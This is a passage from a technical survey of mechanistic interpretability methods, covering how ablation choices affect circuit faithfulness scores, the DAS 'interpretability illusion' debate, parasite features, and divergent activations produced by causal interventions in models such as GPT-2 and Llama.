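Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated their models in the same way. They then retested the IOI circuit, measuring faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

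Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes, which means replacing a head's output for every later component. Ablating an edge replaces the output for only one recipient. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. When they did this at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This version is closest to the original hypothesis, which specified both connections and positions. Ablating heads at all positions lowered the scores, and so did replacing activations with values from one other prompt instead of an average.

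Some seemingly minor choices changed the score. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used for the average activation, and it was higher when the sentence named the recipient second. It also depended on whether the researchers averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25 = 89%, but averaging the separate percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. On individual prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can match the model on average and still be far off on many prompts.

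The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. One example is a compiled model that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the connection, which replaces its signal with one from another prompt, changes nothing, and the circuit can leave it out. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit must then include the connection. Earlier researchers had scored three discovery algorithms that use resampling against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three appeared to fail. When scored against the circuit for resampling, edge-based versions of all three recovered it perfectly.

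The ablation therefore helps define the task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is assumed. A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret unless the researcher also states what replaced the ablated activations.

The choice of unit also affects circuit size. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour that fewer than 100 features mostly explained, which suggested that neurons are a poor basis for small circuits. They counted the numbers in each MLP layer's output as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, before its final matrix multiplication. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits for the same agreement tasks about 100 times smaller. With a better way of choosing neurons, about 200 gave nearly perfect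 faithfulness and completeness.

### Removing many components at once

Discovery methods often measure or estimate each component's effect separately and keep the components with the largest effects. Faithfulness depends on ablating many components together, and their joint effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *MIB* mentions this as a possible reason why exact patching of every edge did poorly on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Exact patching had a CMD of 0.49, while faster approximations reached 0.01 or 0.02. It also used fewer examples because it was so slow, so the cause is uncertain.

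Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the difference. Let $E(S)$ be the fall in logit difference when a researcher replaces all the components in a set $S$ with their activations from the corrupted prompt. Then

$$E(S) = \sum_{i \in S} E(\{i\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T).$$

The cross-interaction xINT is the part of the effect that appears only when the researcher ablates several components together. (Each single effect already includes that component's own interaction with the routes around it.) For two components,

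$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(\{A\}) - E(\{B\}).$$

In the toy model, ablating A or D alone causes no drop, but ablating both causes a drop of 4, so their cross-interaction is 4. If the model had no D, ablating U, A or both would each cause a drop of 4, so the cross-interaction between U and A would be 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. Backups typically have positive cross-interactions, while components that work in sequence typically have negative ones. In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a head that feeds it information had negative cross-interactions.

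The same effect appears between the circuit and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated groups of heads on 1,000 IOI prompts:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less harm than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the individual prompts. The other heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated, shifting the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Testing single heads could not have revealed this value, because it depends on what each group does when the other is missing.

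With the ratio formulas, these results give a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61 and a completeness of (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68 = −0.29. The faithfulness is lower than the original 87%, as expected from Miller and colleagues' findings, because this experiment resampled at all token positions. The negative completeness score means that the remaining heads do worse than no heads at all, so it can't be a share of the behaviour that survives elsewhere.

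Faithfulness and completeness need not add up to 1. With $S$ as the set of all components, their sum is

$$\text{faithfulness} + \text{completeness} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{xINT}(C,\, M \setminus C)}{E(S)}.$$

In the earlier worked example, the sum was 1.20, so the cross-interaction was 0.20 × 3.5 = 0.7. A positive value suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model can partly substitute for each other. The two scores together provide information that neither provides alone, although their sum does not identify the components responsible.

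### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose among candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also reproduces the model's answers better. It compared only circuits of equal size, because larger circuits have an advantage.

They measured the faithfulness of a circuit $S$ on 100 validation prompts as

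$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the circuit and the model assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. A separate behaviour score, $Q$, is the share of answers on 100 new prompts for which the circuit's top answer matches the model's, including the model's mistakes. The year-completion task, called Greater-Than, is an exception: there $Q$ counts any valid later year. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F$.

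For the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four tasks in trained language models and the built-in circuits of ten InterpBench models, which researchers had trained to implement known computations. They used no discovery method. In each circuit, they replaced between one component and three quarters of the components with the same number from outside the circuit. Faithfulness measured by resampling misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the four language-model tasks.

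On Greater-Than, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation. Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, so the faithfulness score was no help under zero ablation. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness had a $Q$ 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods. ACDC removes connections by patching, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks for each ablation used to measure faithfulness. The last column gives the average difference in $Q$ within the misranked pairs under resampling.

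| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Loss under resampling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 1.96 |

The reversal rates under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4%, look worse than the accompanying losses. Each test prompt received replacement activations from three other prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a single changed answer moves $Q$ by a third of a point. The average loss for ACDC is therefore about three answers in 300. Geng and colleagues counted any difference larger than rounding error, so some reversals may be due to the choice of prompts. The overall rate was similar with logit difference (16.4%) and probabilities (18.0%).

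Because $Q$ is measured under resampling, the 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, as Miller and colleagues' results would suggest. It doesn't show which ranking is right. The InterpBench models give stronger evidence against zero ablation because their correct circuits are known. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between the built-in circuit and an altered one, with an average loss of 61 points.

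Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model. A circuit may score well because it works well with the replacement signals, even if it is a worse account of the intact model. To test this, they took 100 pairs from the discovery experiment that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in $Q$ by at least half a point. They then restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits, left the other replacements in place and recalculated faithfulness.

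For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts. These 96 included 49 of the 50 pairs chosen from the resampling results. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough to reverse the ranking, where a group is the excluded connections into one component.

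The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit scores higher, since nothing else changed. It's weaker evidence that restoring them reveals the better circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information the circuit couldn't compute itself. With so many attempts, the same search might also turn correct rankings into wrong ones, and only a test on correctly ranked pairs could rule this out. Context distortion also can't fully explain the misrankings under resampling, because there $F$ and $Q$ both come from circuits running on replaced signals. The two scores use different prompts, and $F$ compares all the probabilities while $Q$ usually compares only the top answers.

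If a discovery method uses faithfulness to decide which connections to keep, better optimisation may make the problem worse. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post on models trained to have few connections, presents evidence that pruning can find circuits that were not in the original model.

### From a sufficient circuit to a named variable

A high faithfulness score is evidence that a set of components is enough to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts when everything else is replaced in a stated way. A completeness score near 0 means that the behaviour largely disappears without those components. Neither score shows which variable the components carry.

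What these scores show depends on whether the prompts vary the rival variables separately, as it does with a single patch. Marks and colleagues built a different circuit for each sentence type, and in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" the subject is always the first noun. A circuit that tracks the subject's grammatical number and one that tracks the first noun's could therefore both score 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, whichever ablation the researcher used.

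Wang and colleagues used other evidence to name the heads in the IOI circuit. They called three heads Name Movers because the heads attended to the correct name, and because the strength of that attention predicted how much they raised the name's logit. They also calculated what each of the three would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

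## Can an intervention succeed by joining directions the model does not join?

A patch along a learned direction changes the output only if the value along that direction differs between the base and source prompts and later computation responds when that value changes. A direction that carries a causal variable has both properties. But a direction is a weighted combination of many numbers, so it can also get one property from one part of the activation and the other from an unrelated part. Distributed alignment search (DAS) may well find such a combination, because it trains the direction only on the output the patch produces.

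*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an interpretability illusion in which patching can change a model's answer by combining two perpendicular directions. The disconnected direction separates the two kinds of prompt, but no later part of the model uses it. The dormant direction can change the output, but the activation along it is almost the same on every prompt. Patching along either direction alone has no effect, but patching along their sum can change the answer.

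### A network with three hidden neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that copies a number $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Neuron $h_1$ is disconnected because its outgoing weight is 0. Neuron $h_2$ has an outgoing weight of 2 but is dormant because its value is 0 for every input. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

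Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, so that the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[v\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\,v = (1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (3,2,1).$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again, although $h_3$ still holds the base value. The two inputs differ by 4 in $h_1$. The patch writes half of that difference into $h_2$, and the weight of 2 doubles it back to 4. Replacing both neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching part of a site can therefore succeed even when patching the whole site fails.

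Patching along an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions has the largest effect. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the patched direction and the disconnected one, the amount written to the dormant direction is proportional to $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is greatest at 45°.

### An unused layer in GPT-2 small

The real example comes from the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small has to answer with the name that occurs only once. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the Name Movers a signal that mainly indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. This signal travels along the residual stream, past the MLP in layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP.

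An MLP layer in GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden values, then uses a matrix to map them back to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on the layer's output. They form the matrix's null space, and the remaining dimensions form its row space.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in these hidden values at the last position of the prompt. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, to make the model prefer the repeated name. Their score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. At 100% the model has no preference, and above 100% it prefers the repeated name. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on new names, objects and places in a new sentence template.

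| What the patch replaces | Hidden values of the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later computation ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

Replacing the activation along the trained MLP direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, while replacing the whole layer's activation slightly strengthened that preference. Without the direction's part in the null space, which can't affect the output by itself, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream, the trained direction worked about as well without its null-space part, and replacing the whole activation had a similar effect.

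These comparisons are two of the diagnostic tests that Makelov and colleagues propose. A third compares how well the two parts of the direction separate ordinary prompts. In the MLP layer, the ignored part separated the two name orders much better than the part that affects the output. Makelov and colleagues also measured what the layer adds to the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names. That contribution normally depends only weakly on name order, but the dependence was strong after the patch.

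The residual-stream test required more prior knowledge. Every direction there is read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as read only if it affected the queries of the three Name Mover heads. Those queries depend on 192 of the 768 dimensions. They could choose those heads only because Wang and colleagues had already mapped the circuit. The trained direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the Name Movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the S-Inhibition heads write to it. This is much better evidence for a causal variable than the patching score alone, because it identifies which components write the signal and which read it.

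### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find an illusory direction in any MLP layer that sits between two components when the earlier one passes a signal to the later one through the residual stream. The layer receives the signal as part of its input, so some direction in its hidden values will separate the prompts. Its output matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. Both can be true even if the layer has learned nothing about the task.

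Researchers tested this by drawing random weights for the MLP layer, scaled so that its output was the usual size. They trained a direction in the random layer's hidden values and patched along it. They then added the resulting change in the random layer's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching along the direction in the trained layer did. Anyone who relied on the patching score would have concluded that random weights represent name order.

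The same pattern appears in factual recall. Patching one trained direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 XL could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the part of the direction in the null space eliminated the effect, and replacing the whole activation did almost nothing.

This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP layer's output matrix, also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention on one direction, and that intervention also depended almost entirely on the part of the direction that the model ignores. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new route to the answer, so its success doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

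### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The group includes researchers who developed DAS, and they regard these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. (Atticus Geiger is also a co-author of the conference version of the original paper, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the same title.)

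Their main objection is that the null-space test can reject a direction everyone accepts as genuine. In the three-neuron network, that direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and patching along it copies only $h_3$. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, and removing the direction's component perpendicular to them leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would classify $h_3$ as illusory.

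The 20% figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a vector of length 1, and at that length the same direction restores the full output of 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, though Wu and colleagues expected it to increase the loss. The rescaled test still fails in this network, but now because the illusory direction reduces to the same vector as $h_3$ and also keeps 100% of its effect, so the test can't distinguish the two. This happens because the network's output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer, whereas the output of GPT-2 small's MLP layer depends on 768 dimensions.

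Wu and colleagues also make a broader argument that does not depend on this calculation. There is no reason for the directions in which inputs make activations vary to match exactly the directions that later layers read. A genuine representation will therefore usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore. A patch along it then has a null-space component, so that component alone is not evidence of a false explanation. Wu and colleagues add that ordinary patches on whole neurons, such as $h_3$, also have a null-space component. They also note that a network can implement the same function in two ways at once, as in $x - x + x$, where either positive copy could count as the one that reaches the output.

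Makelov and colleagues had made a related concession about their small network. If its hidden layer is described with three rotated axes, the illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and $h_3$ becomes a mixture of a disconnected axis and a dormant one. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description. They argue that the ambiguity is less serious in a transformer, because a similar rotation would have to mix the hidden values of an MLP layer with the residual stream. This argument depends on treating components as meaningful units, which they support with evidence that attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs.

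Wu and colleagues also think the experiments failed to find structure. The patches in MLP layers changed the model's top answer to the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They contrast this result with accuracies of around 85% in their own study of Alpaca. They attribute the reported illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

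The low accuracy is a fair objection to any claim that the MLP direction controls the answer by itself, but it is a less convincing explanation of the other results. Four heads write the name-order signal, so one component could contribute a lot without changing the top answer, which is why Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit difference. Poor training also doesn't explain why the effect came mostly from a part of the direction that has no effect by itself. In factual recall, the patches did change the answer.

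### What the two groups disagree about

Part of the disagreement is empirical. It concerns how strong and repeatable the effects are, and whether the MLP layer takes part in the task during a normal run. The −8% result doesn't settle the second question, because the layer may play no role, or it may contain two subspaces that both carry name order and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but prefer the first, because they doubt that near-perfect cancellation is common and because random weights also produce the effect.

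The rest of the disagreement is about what "faithful" should mean. Wu and colleagues call an algorithm a faithful explanation if it predicts the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. By that standard, the illusory direction in the three-neuron network is as good as $h_3$, because patching either one gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Makelov and colleagues also require the direction to carry the variable when there is no intervention.

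The choice of definition determines what a successful patch is evidence for, but we can't find out which definition is better by running more patches of the same kind. Someone who wants to control the output may not care which route the patch uses. The claim that a model computes a variable and then uses it is about the model's normal computation, so it needs the stricter definition.

### Parasite features

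Unrestricted non-linear maps can provably match any network to any algorithm. *Parasite Features* describes a related problem with linear maps. A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, with a steering direction, which changes the output. The alignment map links the two even though the model does not use the first to control the second.

They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They add one neuron that is −1 after "man" and +1 after "woman". It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number would make the model favour "are" after "The woman next to the counter" and "is" after "The man next to the counter". A researcher could then report that the model uses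 gender to choose the verb's number.

That neuron is disconnected in the same sense as $h_1$, but a parasite feature doesn't need a disconnected direction. Later layers of a real model may read gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction need not be dormant either, since verb number varies in ordinary text. There may therefore be no ignored part for the null-space test to remove, so the test can miss a parasite feature. *Parasite Features* accepts the argument by Wu and colleagues that using the null space is not wrong in itself. It objects to combining two causally unrelated directions, and treats the earlier illusion as a special case of this.

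### When a linear map can create one

The main theorem concerns an algorithm with one yes-or-no variable. It guarantees that some invertible linear map will make the network pass the causal abstraction test for that algorithm under three assumptions:

1. There is a steering direction. Above a certain positive value along it, the network gives the output that the algorithm assigns to "yes", and below the corresponding negative value it gives the output for "no".
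2. There is a discriminative direction. All "yes" inputs lie above some positive value along it, and all "no" inputs lie below the corresponding negative value.
3. The classes are far enough apart compared with the variation inside them. A swap between classes must be able to cross the steering thresholds, while a swap within a class must not. The two directions also can't lie along the same line.

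None of these requires the network to use the discriminative direction to set the steering direction. To see how the map connects them, write the patch as

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big[r\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\,w.$$

The patch reads the difference between the prompts along $r$ and writes it along $w$. In a general linear map, $r$ and $w$ can be different directions, so the map can read gender and write verb number. It can also multiply the difference by any factor.

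Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, masculine subjects have discriminative values between −1.05 and −0.95, and feminine subjects have values between 0.95 and 1.05. Every prompt has a steering value between −3 and −2, and the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1. If the map multiplies the difference between two subjects' discriminative values by 3, replacing a masculine subject's value with a feminine one adds at least 1.9 × 3 = 5.7 to the steering value. This raises the steering value to at least 2.7, so the verb becomes plural. Replacing one masculine subject's value with another's changes the steering value by at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the verb stays singular. Any factor between about 2.1 and 10 would work.

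The proof also requires the unpatched network to give the algorithm's answer already, which the theorem does not state. This is necessary because the patch changes nothing when the base and source are the same prompt. A model that can add meets this condition for an addition algorithm, but an English model does not meet it for an algorithm that requires "are" after "The woman next to the counter". The theorem therefore doesn't fully cover the gender example, although the construction still explains how swaps between genders can change the verb.

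In the rotations used in ordinary DAS, $r$ and $w$ must be the same direction and have length 1, so a rotation can't amplify the difference. A second theorem, which covers rotations, therefore makes stricter assumptions. Each class must lie further from zero on the discriminative direction than the largest steering value plus the steering threshold, and variation within a class must be small along both directions. In the example above, the classes would have to lie more than 4 from zero instead of 0.95. When both prompts start at the same steering value, an equal mixture of the two directions would move that value by only about 1, which is far too little to produce a plural verb. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, but they can still succeed by joining directions the model does not join.

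### Making gender control the verb

The experiments in *Parasite Features* used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then stretches the plane formed by two of the new coordinates. The patch replaces one of those two coordinates.

In Pythia-1b, the researchers trained such maps on 400 pairs of sentences with masculine and feminine subjects. All the subjects were singular, but the target was a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. They patched the last token of the subject in 50 new pairs and measured the change in the log-odds of the target verb form. The patches had a strong effect across layers, more consistently than rotations did.

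The researchers repeated the experiment in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best patch multiplied the odds of the target form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the best rotation did about as well as the more flexible map, multiplying the odds by about 12. The researchers leave open whether that rotation found a parasite feature. A change in odds is a weaker result than a change in the top answer, because "is" may still be more likely than "are" after a twelvefold change in the odds.

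Another task produced a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. The model read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives did not appear in training, the patch made the target judgement 37 times more likely relative to the other one, on average. Testing on new words therefore did not expose this map, although testing on new names had exposed the flexible non-linear maps in the indirect object task.

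### The carried digit

The hypothesis that gender determines verb number is implausible. The second main experiment tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which the *MIB* benchmark includes as a hypothesis about Llama-3.1-8B. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a patch replaces only the carry variable in the first sum with its value from the second, the model should answer 81.

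Rotations had failed to find the carry variable, but the more flexible maps could control the tens digit accurately. In a further test, the carry had to add or subtract a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and the maps achieved at least 96.6% accuracy for every number. No sensible addition algorithm would use the carry to change the answer by 7. Since the maps work for these numbers too, their success with 10 is not evidence that the model uses the patched direction to carry. The model may still have a carry variable, stored elsewhere or non-linearly.

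### Mapping the output

To find out what the maps had learned, the researchers examined the plane formed by the two stretched coordinates. They moved the activation of a randomly chosen test prompt to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed at each one. They measured the shift between singular and plural verbs for the gender task, and the change in the numerical answer for addition.

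In both tasks, the unpatched prompts formed two clusters along one diagonal of the plane, separated by gender or by whether the sum involved a carry. Both clusters lay in a region where the output did not change. The regions that produced a different output lay on either side of it, along the other diagonal. Moving an activation from one cluster towards the other therefore had no effect on the output, which changed only when the patch also moved the activation along the other diagonal.

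The researchers made the same map for genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b, using prompts with singular and plural subjects. Each kind of prompt lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. A single direction could both separate the prompts and control the verb.

*Parasite Features* uses the right angle between the two directions as a sign of a parasite feature. The positions of the prompts are probably more informative, because stretching the plane can change the angle but can't move a prompt across the boundary between two output regions. The contrast is less surprising for the gender task than for addition. The model normally gives singular verbs after both "man" and "woman", so the two groups had to lie in the same output region.

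### What the ablation adds

If the model needs the plane to add, removing it should cause errors. Deleting both of its dimensions from the residual stream after layer 20 lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The learned plane therefore mattered slightly more than a random one, but the loss was tiny. With random digits, 45% of additions involve a carry, so a model that had completely lost the carry should make far more mistakes.

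This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on this plane alone, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use the plane at all. Later components may compensate for an ablation, as the work on self-repair found, and the researchers acknowledge this. The model could also store the carry in several places, so that removing one copy has little effect. They couldn't run a comparable test for gender because the model doesn't perform that task.

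The definition of a parasite feature has a similar gap. It requires the two directions to be "causally independent", which *Parasite Features* defines only informally. According to the paper, it should usually be enough either that the directions represent conceptually unrelated properties or that moving along the discriminative direction does not shift the boundary at which steering changes the output. Neither condition is strictly necessary.

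Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition, but a carry and a change of 10 in the answer do not, because arithmetic connects them. The argument that the carry feature is parasitic therefore relies on the output map, the ablation and the success with other numbers. A general test would need a definition of independence that researchers could apply without already knowing how the model adds.

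## Does it matter if the altered state is one the model never produces?

The interventions that joined unrelated directions worked by moving an activation to a value that ordinary prompts never produce. In the three-neuron network, the second neuron is 0 for every input unless a patch sets it to 2. In the addition experiment, the answer changed only in parts of the plane that contained no activations from unpatched prompts.

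A network's weights determine an output for every possible activation, including those it never computes from real text. Training adjusts the weights only on activations the network computes, so its response to others can be accidental. If a patch creates such an activation and the model then answers "are", the answer may come from a neuron that never fires on ordinary text. In that case, the patch shows that the model can produce "are" through that neuron, but not that it does so when it is given "keys".

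Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set that natural inputs produce. They found that several common methods produce divergent activations, and argue that this undermines some claims but not others.

### How an edit leaves the natural set

Copying part of an activation combines numbers from two prompts, and that combination may never occur naturally. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The source (1, 0) and the base (0, 1) both lie on the disc's edge. Copying the first number from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel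 to the axes contains every such combination of its points. The argument also applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), but there the box's sides must be parallel to the rotated axes.

Copying a whole activation avoids the problem at the site where it is inserted, because the model produced that activation on the source prompt. But copying can still create an unnatural combination across positions, such as a plural noun followed by words whose activations already encode a singular subject.

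Grant and colleagues measured how far edited activations diverge from the natural ones they are meant to imitate. They tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two conditions' average activations, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions, both in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also tested Boundless DAS on the price task from the Alpaca study. Their main measure was Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger between edited and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations. They also used local PCA distance, which is how far an activation lies from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural ones. Grant and colleagues stress that these differences don't by themselves make a method invalid.

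Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, also found that sparse autoencoder reconstructions differ from natural activations. They trained a network on one billion activations from a small Llama model to generate new ones. They then measured the distance between sets of activations by comparing their averages and spreads. The network's best samples were 0.53 from real activations, while the autoencoder's reconstructions were 1.99 away. Two sets of real activations were 0.22 apart.

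Steering, which adds a direction to an activation to change the model's behaviour, raises the same problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving activations in a straight line between concepts such as days of the week takes them far from those the model naturally produces. Luo and colleagues used their network to move steered activations back towards natural ones, which made the model's text more fluent at the same steering strength.

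### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. Let $\psi$ stand for everything the network computes after the edited site, and $X$ for a set of natural activations. A change $v$ has no effect on behaviour if

$$\psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

Later layers may also correct some changes to activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that successive layers move perturbed activations back towards natural ones, which would explain why models tolerate small edits.

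Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

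The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation:

| | Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
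| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. In the first, the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural activation. The second produces the same hidden values as the first natural A activation, so everything computed from them is natural too. Both patched activations are 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so we can't use that distance to tell the pernicious case from the harmless one.

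Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. This lowers the score in the first case to 0, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But the correction moves the second patched activation to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so its score also falls to 0. In this example, a researcher relying on the correction would reject the harmless patch along with the pernicious one.

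A patch can also give the expected answer in one context and change how the model responds in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which depends on a separate context signal. In ordinary runs, the signal must exceed at least 1.25 for the network to answer C. After the first patch, 0.75 is enough. Tests with signals below 0.75 would not reveal the difference.

Whether divergence is a problem therefore depends on the claim. If the edit works through a hidden pathway, that undermines a claim about the model's normal computation, but not a claim that the edit can control the answer.

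### Penalising divergence during training

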